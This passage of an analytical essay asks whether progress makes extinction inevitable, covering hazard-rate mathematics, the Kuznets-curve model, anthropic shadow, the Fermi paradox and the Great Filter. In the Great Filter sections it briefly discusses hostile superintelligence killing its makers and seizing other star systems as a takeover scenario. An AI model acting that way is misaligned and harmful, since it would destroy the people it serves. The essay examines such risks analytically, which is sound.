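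In the LessWrong discussion, one reader doubts that people will build defences in time even when they could. The reader observes that nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged, and that even COVID-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but a weaker one to call extinction inevitable, because people would have to keep neglecting defences that they could decide to build at any time.

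## Whether a small risk repeated forever becomes a certainty

If every century carries some small chance of disaster, disaster is certain over enough centuries when that chance stays the same, but not always when it shrinks. The argument that extinction is inevitable because defences only have to fail once therefore doesn't hold for every risk.

Let h₁ be the hazard rate in the first century, meaning the chance of extinction during that century. Let h₂ be the chance in the second century if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then

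(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

If the hazard is always 10 per cent per century, the chance of survival is 35 per cent after ten centuries and about 1 in 38,000 after a hundred, and it tends to zero. If the hazard instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each century, every century still carries some danger, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 81 per cent.

As long as no single hazard is 100 per cent, the product stays above zero exactly when the hazards add up to a finite number. The halving hazards add up to 20 per cent, while the constant ones add up to infinity. Extinction can be certain even if the hazard falls towards zero. If the hazard is 10 per cent divided by the number of the century (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), the sum grows very slowly but eventually passes any limit.

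| Chance of surviving | Constant 10% | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 100 centuries | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| 1 million centuries | practically zero | 24% | 81% |
| Forever | zero | zero | 81% |

The last two columns have the same hazards for the first two centuries, so people living then couldn't tell from experience which future they were in.

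Even a constant risk from technology doesn't guarantee that technology will destroy humanity, because a natural disaster could do so first. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year. If technology and nature each posed a constant risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, they would be equally likely to end humanity first.

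### Dangers that last and dangers that come once

A risk can accumulate forever only if something keeps renewing it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies Bostrom's distinction between state and step hazards to AI. State hazard builds up every month that a dangerous system exists. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger system, however long the advance takes. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. During a pause there is no step hazard, but state hazard continues to build up.

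Bostrom's urn contains only step hazard, since the danger comes from drawing a ball and people who stopped drawing would be safe. But if a technology that could kill everyone already exists, stopping research leaves its hazard in place, and a constant hazard makes eventual disaster certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this by imagining a world that keeps returning to the technology of 1924. It would be safer at first, but it would relive the past century's nuclear standoffs until one went wrong.

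So giving up progress could guarantee a catastrophe that progress might have prevented. This holds only if present technology could cause extinction, which is doubtful for nuclear weapons, since a war that killed most people might well leave survivors.

### The time of perils

Many people who think the present is very dangerous also expect the danger to pass. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", when a civilization has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to limit that power. He wrote that if humanity keeps gaining power without wisdom, "we will surely destroy ourselves". In his account, civilizations that get through this period are then fairly safe.

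Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, examines this hope in *High risk, low reward*. He assumes a risk of 20 per cent a century, close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six up to 2100. If the risk never falls, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries. If it falls to almost nothing after two centuries, humanity has a 64 per cent chance of surviving that long. The chance is 11 per cent if the fall takes ten centuries, and about 1 in 70,000 if it takes fifty. The hope is therefore worth much only if the time of perils is short.

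Thorstad points out that pessimists have trouble explaining why the period of high risk would be short. They think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more destructive still. For the risk to fall soon, people would have to become far better at controlling technology.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow up and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad points out that if unity led a country with 5 per cent of the world's people to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, it would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction. He thinks pessimists need a much bigger change than that.

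A single reduction in risk, however large, also can't make the hazards add up to a finite number if the risk then stays constant above zero. If people cut the risk from 20 per cent a century to one in a million a century and it stayed there, humanity could expect to last about a hundred million years. That would be a huge practical gain, but extinction would still be certain eventually.

Others hope that settling space will keep humanity safe. Thorstad replies that it would mainly protect against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. A pathogen or a hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but founding them would take many millennia.

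Thorstad is probably right about the next few centuries. In the longer run, though, founding new settlements could keep a constant hazard from making extinction certain. Suppose every settlement faces the same hazard forever, but founds two others on average before it dies. If settlements are founded and die at steady random rates, the line from one settlement has a 50 per cent chance of dying out, and ten separate lines have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of all dying out. Humanity could therefore survive even though every settlement eventually dies. This works only if settlements fail independently, but vacuum decay or a hostile superintelligence could destroy many of them together.

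Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example through one competent system managing the risks. He says the question is too large for his paper. This omission is now serious because AI is both the most plausible source of a permanent reduction in risk and one of the largest sources of danger.

### Whether wealth makes people safer

The most developed argument that hazards will fall comes from economics. As people get richer, each additional purchase adds less to their lives, while staying alive becomes worth more, so they spend more on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this reasoning to civilization as a whole.

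In their model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. People actually consume a fraction x of this and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by not using dangerous technologies. The yearly hazard is proportional to

A^α · x^β.

Both exponents are positive, so better technology raises the hazard and giving up consumption lowers it. A planner chooses x to balance present comfort against the risk of losing the future, and may care little about the distant future.

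At first people are poor, so the planner gives up no consumption and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts to give some up and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

Long-run survival in the model depends on two conditions. The first is that β is larger than α, which means the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption the same and spent all the gains from better technology on safety. If the hazard didn't fall even then, they could avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing.

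The second condition concerns γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. If γ is above 1, the hazard eventually falls by a steady percentage each year, so its sum over all years is finite and humanity may survive forever. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, and catastrophe is certain, as in the table's middle column. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

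Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the case where γ is 1.5, which they take as a central estimate from economic research. They set today's hazard at 0.1 per cent a year. In the simulation, the hazard peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent.

That figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, since they chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see. It also depends on people consuming a shrinking fraction of what they could. With these settings, that fraction eventually falls by about 1.2 per cent a year. After three centuries at that rate, it would be less than 3 per cent. People would still be about 11 times richer than at the start, because technology would have grown 400-fold, but every generation would have to resist consuming the rest.

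The model also assumes that enough sacrifice can push the hazard arbitrarily close to zero. If spending could not remove a final risk of one in a billion a year, the sum would be infinite again. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner found that an eventual catastrophe may also be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

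Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but doubts that it applies to the risks pessimists fear most. Safety technology can be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. Governments also have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits other countries and later generations. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* adds that fear of being conquered can lead a country to build dangerous weapons no matter how rich it is.

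Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on good policy. In their example of what can happen without it, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, reducing the hazard in proportion to 1/t², while technology increases it. If technology grows like the square root of t, the hazards have a finite sum and survival is possible. If someone speeds technology up so that it grows faster than t, the sum becomes infinite and survival becomes impossible.

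Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of research and of total spending, and that complying with major health, safety and environmental rules in the United States has become much more expensive since 1970. But people who pay for health care mostly benefit from it themselves. Ord estimated that the world spent only about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, although Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true effort was much larger because ordinary regulation also reduces that risk.

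In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, because dangerous technologies already exist and so stopping growth isn't safe. Their conclusion is much less clear if most of the danger comes from making new discoveries. When each discovery carries its own fixed risk, faster growth only makes the same risks come sooner, and stopping altogether is safest.

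Hazards could also rise. In the survival model from *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, if the number of people able to destroy civilization grows by 1 per cent a year, the time civilization has an even chance of surviving falls from 600 years to about 190.

### Is faster science worth the danger?

Clancy considers a more immediate choice, whether to speed up science when it might soon let more people engineer deadly viruses. Ignoring those dangers, Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Speeding up science would remain worthwhile unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15 per cent of people each year, or 12 million at today's population. The forecasts Clancy considers best are far lower.

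The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less certain. In one version of Clancy's model, which uses the forecasts of the tournament's subject experts, faster science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare. With the superforecasters' much lower figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the risk to outweigh the benefits. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but whether to speed up science depends on which group is right, and that disagreement is unresolved.

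The same tournament gives some evidence on whether the danger will pass. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period was about 1 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. Taken at face value, these figures imply a risk of about 0.35 per cent a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.05 per cent a year between 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters' estimates imply a risk that hardly changes, from 0.06 to 0.05 per cent a year.

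The more worried group therefore seems to expect something like a time of perils. The comparison is rough, because the median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 may come from different people, and a pandemic of this size would fall far short of extinction. A forecast that stops in 2100 also can't show whether the hazards will keep falling after that.

### What a safe record shows about the urn

People have made a great many inventions and are still here. To see how reassuring this is, suppose that each draw from Bostrom's urn has the same unknown chance p of being black. Suppose also that before the first draw, every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After n safe draws, the chance that the next m will all be safe is

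(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 100 safe draws, the chance of another 100 is about 50 per cent, and the chance of another 10,000 is 1 per cent. Each safe draw makes the next one look safer, since after n of them the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). But these chances shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the chance of drawing safely forever is zero.

The assumption that every value of p is equally likely already contains the conclusion that the black ball must eventually come. Under that assumption, the chance that p is exactly 0 is zero, just as a dart that lands at random on a ruler has no chance of hitting exactly the end. So the calculation rules out an urn without black balls before anyone has drawn anything, and endless drawing from any other urn is bound to produce a black ball.

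Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that the urn contains no black balls, and spread the other 50 per cent evenly as before. A hundred safe draws are certain if the urn has no black balls, but have only a 1 in 101 chance otherwise. After those draws, the chance that the urn has none, and so that people can go on drawing forever, is 101/102, or about 99 per cent.

Someone who initially gave a 1 per cent chance that the urn had no black balls would end up at about 50 per cent, while someone who started at zero would stay there even after a billion safe draws. The certainty in "must" can therefore come entirely from the prior, which is what someone believed before seeing the evidence.

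Neither prior should settle anyone's view of real technology, because the calculation treats all inventions as random draws from one urn, with the plough counting as much as gene editing. But newer inventions are more powerful, and a long run of harmless tools is little evidence of whether engineered organisms or superintelligence would be safe. It also isn't clear how to count the draws. Counting every patent would make the same history look far more reassuring than counting only the major technologies.

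### Could survivors have seen anything else?

The record of safe draws is also biased, because only survivors can count them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this observer selection effect makes people systematically underestimate how often potentially fatal disasters happen.

Suppose each of 1,000 inhabited planets has a 50 per cent chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given period, and nine eruptions in ten end all life. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, 450 lose all life and 50 survive an eruption. Only one in eleven of the 550 surviving planets has an eruption in its record, so their inhabitants might conclude that eruptions are 5.5 times rarer than they are. If every eruption were fatal, no surviving planet would have one in its record, however frequent eruptions were.

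Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but says it leaves out the evidence that the planet survived. Suppose a planet has lasted eleven periods with one eruption, and its inhabitants wonder whether the chance of an eruption is one in two or one in eleven per period. If they take their survival for granted, the record of only one eruption favours one in two by about 4 to 1. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive eleven periods if the chance is one in eleven. Together, the two facts favour one in eleven by about 72 to 1.

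They would get the same answer for a coin that had landed heads once in eleven throws. The deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference, because under either hypothesis the planet had the same one in ten chance of surviving its single eruption.

The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Thomas compares two studies of the Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out people over 100 who follow the diet, their long lives prove nothing about it, because some people would live that long on any diet. But if the researcher picks young followers of the diet at random and all of them reach 100, the diet looks very good. Ćirković and colleagues' argument works only if our position resembles that of the people in the first study rather than the second.

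To show that it fails, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence, except that she knows she is the human rather than the Martian, and it is hard to see how she could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

This seems convincing for a particular planet that someone could have picked out in advance. It is less clearly right in a universe with so many planets that observers were bound to appear somewhere, since those observers would all look back on a safe past. Thomas acknowledges that philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers depends on the outcome. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, also rejected the effect, but its author was "extremely uncertain" about it.

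If Thomas is right, our survival so far is strong evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, which is roughly a million times more likely if that risk is one in 100 million a year than if it is one in 14,000. The same reasoning would also lower the maximum rate of sterilising disasters that Tegmark and Bostrom derived from the Earth's age, from one per 2.5 billion years to one per 4.5 billion.

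The record of dangerous technology is far too short to be reassuring in the same way. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and there is no record for mirror bacteria. Even if nuclear weapons had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, humanity would have a 45 per cent chance of surviving 80 years.

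## What the absence of visible aliens tells us

Humanity has had dangerous technology for only a short time, but other civilizations might have had it for much longer. If astronomers found the ruins of a thousand civilizations that had all died soon after making the same discovery, we would have excellent evidence that progress leads to extinction. They have found neither ruins nor living civilizations, and some people argue that this absence also suggests that progress leads to extinction.

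Over lunch in 1950, Enrico Fermi asked other physicists where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has over 100 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) imagines a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds. At a tenth of the speed of light, such craft could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they might need 20 million years, still a short time compared with the billions of years evolution took on Earth.

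### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) lists nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilization that spreads visibly across space. They include the first molecule that copies itself, complex cells, sex, and animals with big brains that use tools. Humanity has reached the eighth. None of the billion trillion or so stars in view seems to have produced a civilization that completed the ninth, so at least one step must be extremely improbable. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes completing all nine steps so improbable.

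The absence of visible aliens is a bad sign for our future only if most of the filter is ahead of us, because then almost every civilization that gets as far as ours fails to go much further. If most of it is behind us, we have already been very lucky. Bostrom suggests that the most likely filter ahead of us is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always destroys them. This is close to the claim that progress must destroy humanity, but it applies to every intelligent species.

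Most dangers are far too unreliable to explain why we see no aliens. Suppose a million civilizations have reached our stage. If 99 per cent destroy themselves, 10,000 remain. If only one in a hundred of those decides to expand, that still leaves a hundred, any one of which could have filled the galaxy. To leave fewer than one survivor on average, a danger would have to destroy more than 99.9999 per cent of the original million.

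Asteroids and supervolcanoes fail this test because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. A collapse like the Roman Empire's fails too, since a civilization could recover from a thousand such collapses and still have had time to reach us. Hanson makes a similar objection to the idea that advanced civilizations become too peaceful or spiritual to expand. This would have to be true of nearly all civilizations, including any small group within them that had a spacecraft.

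Several moderate dangers might together act as a filter. If there were twenty independent dangers and each destroyed half the civilizations that faced it, about one in a million would survive them all. But the dangers would probably not be independent, because a civilization careful enough to survive one would be more likely to survive the others.

Even a filter this strong would let one civilization in a million through, so it would not make extinction inevitable. A filter could also keep civilizations out of sight without destroying them. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) looks for the most mundane explanation for the absence of visible aliens, and considers whether technology has limits that make civilizations hard to detect and give them little reason to explore.

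### Which candidates would leave the sky empty?

A hostile superintelligence is a poor explanation for the absence of visible aliens. If it killed its makers because it wanted their energy and materials, it would have the same reason to take over other star systems, and we should see it instead of them. The astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI typically ends civilizations within 200 years, before they can establish themselves on several planets. That would explain why we don't see the civilizations, but we should still see the AIs that outlived them. The proposal works better if the AI dies with its makers, perhaps because it helps them fight a war while it still depends on their power stations.

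In *The Great Filter hypothesis*, Dougan (2026) offers another possible explanation for the missing machines: populations shrink until they die out, and their machines, which never become conscious, stop working without them. But von Neumann's self-copying automaton needs only instructions, not consciousness. And if even one group in one civilization kept having enough children, its population would not die out.

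*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that AI-run expansion through space could be much less visible than astronomers usually assume, and that they should look for alien artefacts as well as galaxy-sized engineering. If such expansion is that hard to see, both hostile and friendly machines could be common without our having noticed them.

An organism or machine that never left its planet better explains why we see no aliens, since a world overrun by mirror bacteria, for example, would send out no signals. But nearly every civilization would have to make the same mistake before any of its people could live elsewhere. For mirror life to be the filter, hardly any other civilization could have recognised the danger in advance, as scientists on Earth did, and acted on the warning. Grey goo has a further problem. A machine that can copy itself from raw materials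 is a large part of what a self-copying spacecraft needs, so a civilization able to destroy itself this way would also be close to being able to spread through space.

Vacuum decay is harder to test because a bubble would arrive with almost no warning. Never having seen one is therefore weak evidence that civilizations don't start them. If civilizations often did, anyone still alive would have to live where no civilization in view had yet done so, and would probably see no aliens. But people would also see no aliens if civilizations were rare. Hanson's calculation doesn't address this problem because it assumes that the universe has survived in its familiar state.

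### Why an empty galaxy might be unsurprising

The filter has to be ahead of us only if many civilizations have reached our stage. People usually estimate their number with the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which stars form by factors such as the fraction of stars with planets, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts, and how long a civilization remains detectable. Most people use a single best guess for each factor.

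*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how misleading it can be to use a single estimate for each uncertain factor. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine numbers, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each number at random from its range, the galaxy has none 21 per cent of the time, because a few low numbers can make the product tiny.

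Sandberg and his co-authors then used ranges meant to reflect what scientists know. They were least certain about the origin of life, where one standard deviation covered 50 orders of magnitude. The average result was 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. They put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 per cent, and in the observable universe at 38 per cent.

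Taking into account that nobody has seen any aliens raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent. The ranges are wide because some observations are much more informative than others. The lack of any settlement in our part of the galaxy changes the figures a great deal, but hearing nothing from nearby stars changes them little, because ordinary human radio signals would be detectable only within about 60 light years.

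The silence also changes our estimates of some terms in the equation far more than others. It lowers the median estimate of how often life starts by a factor of at least seven, and in one version by about 10³⁷, but lowers the median lifetime of civilizations by a factor of two at most. The estimate of how often life starts can fall further because it is the most uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the empty sky is only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct. It is consistent with the claim that progress destroys every civilization, but can also be explained without that claim.

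Their result depends heavily on the wide range for the origin of life. If life always started and every other term took the lowest value they allow, the expected number of civilizations in the galaxy would be 0.00001. They count us as alone in the observable universe when that number is below 10⁻¹⁰, which even with those lowest values requires life to start on fewer than one suitable planet in 100,000. Someone confident that life starts more easily than that should reject the 38 per cent figure. But nobody has seen life start or knows how it did, so that confidence is hard to justify.

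### Why fossils on Mars would be bad news

The danger ahead depends on how easily life reaches our stage. Suppose reaching it is either easy, so that there have been many civilizations like ours, or so hard that we are the only one. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance of a filter ahead that stops virtually everyone. The absence of visible aliens then rules out only the case where reaching our stage is easy and no such filter lies ahead.

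| Chance that reaching our stage is easy, before considering the silence | Chance of a near-universal filter ahead, after considering it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

This is why Bostrom hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had started independently on two planets of the same star, it would probably be common across the galaxy, and one of the best candidates for a filter in our past would be ruled out. Fossils of complex animals would be much worse news than fossils of bacteria, because they would rule out more candidates.

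In September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported in *Nature* that NASA's Perseverance rover had found organic carbon in an ancient Martian mudstone, along with small spots rich in the iron minerals vivianite and greigite. Microbes often produce these minerals on Earth, but chemical reactions can also produce them without life. The team therefore called the find a potential biosignature. The rover drilled a sample, but no laboratory on Earth has been able to examine it.

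We might learn little about how easily life starts even from definite fossils on Mars. Meteorites could have carried living cells between Mars and Earth, in which case the two planets would provide only one example of life starting. Fossils of simple cells would also not show how likely the later steps in evolution are. Bostrom notes that complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats the genetic code and symbolic language as further bottlenecks.

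The time a step took on Earth is a poor guide to its difficulty. Hanson imagines someone with an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The fourth would normally take ten hours and the fifth a hundred. In the rare cases where all five open in time, these two average about 14 minutes each, because slower attempts run out of time. People can look back only on a history in which every step succeeded, so a step that took a few hundred million years might have been a thousand times harder than another that took just as long.

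### Whether our own existence is evidence

The calculations so far have treated humanity's existence as uninformative, because people could ask the question only on a planet where intelligent life had arisen. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, argue that our existence should count as evidence against theories that make civilizations extremely unlikely anywhere. When they reran Sandberg's model, it gave a 48 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 26 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Counting humanity's existence as evidence lowered these figures to 32 and 2.4 per cent. They did not include the lack of detected aliens as evidence, and they acknowledge that their premise is disputed.

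The self-indication assumption is bolder and makes our prospects look much worse. It holds that we should think a possible world more likely the more observers like us it contains. If the easy past in the table produces a million civilizations and the hard past only one, the chance of a filter ahead in the first row rises from 2 per cent to over 99.9 per cent, because worlds with an easy past and a deadly future contain so many civilizations at our stage. Katja Grace made an argument of this kind in 2010.

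But the result depends on the 1 per cent chance assumed at the start. If we started instead with a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a reliable filter, that chance would rise only to about one in a million.

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) apply the assumption to civilizations that expand and crowd out later ones. Let q be the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to expand. They find that we should divide our probability for each value of q by q, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Someone who thought q equally likely to be one in two or one in a hundred would end up 98 per cent sure of the lower value. A survey that found no expanding civilizations would not change this result.

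A civilization might fail to expand because it chose to stay at home, but Olson and Ord show that the correction makes every independent danger that all civilizations face look worse, including extinction. The same reasoning strongly favours low speeds for practical spacecraft, which they suggest as a test. If much faster spacecraft turn out to be feasible, something in the argument is probably wrong. Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from our own existence, so the argument is a reason to take the danger more seriously, but it doesn't prove that no civilization escapes it.

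### Civilizations that expand

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, begin with a different puzzle, which is why humans appeared so early. If a planet has to get through six hard steps, one that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce a civilization. Many small stars will shine for hundreds or thousands of times as long as the Sun, so most civilizations should appear in the distant future. (Earth is fairly late among the planets formed so far, but early if the distant future counts too.)

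"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" proposes that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no room for later ones to arise. In its model, these civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of space, and ours could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. We don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Their light doesn't get far ahead of them, so most civilizations whose light had reached us would have reached us too.

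Hanson and colleagues mention that such a civilization might instead set off vacuum decay. The bubbles would impose the same deadline on later civilizations, and nobody would see them coming. That deadline would explain why we appeared so early, which is the closest thing to positive astronomical evidence for any of the candidates, but the evidence is very weak. Ordinary expansion explains our early arrival just as well, and it doesn't require triggering vacuum decay, which may be impossible. And if planets around small, long-lived stars can't support complex life, we may not be especially early.

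The model also links humanity's chance of expanding through space to the number of quiet civilizations, those that never expand visibly. If more than about one in 10,000 civilizations go on to expand, we should not expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy. So anyone who gives humanity a one in a hundred chance of spreading through space should expect that the galaxy has never had another civilization.

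A radio signal from a living civilization in our galaxy would therefore be alarming. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, then under the model we should expect to find one active now only if fewer than about one in ten million expand. The signal would be much stronger evidence of a filter ahead than the silence is, although we still wouldn't know whether the others had died out or survived without expanding.
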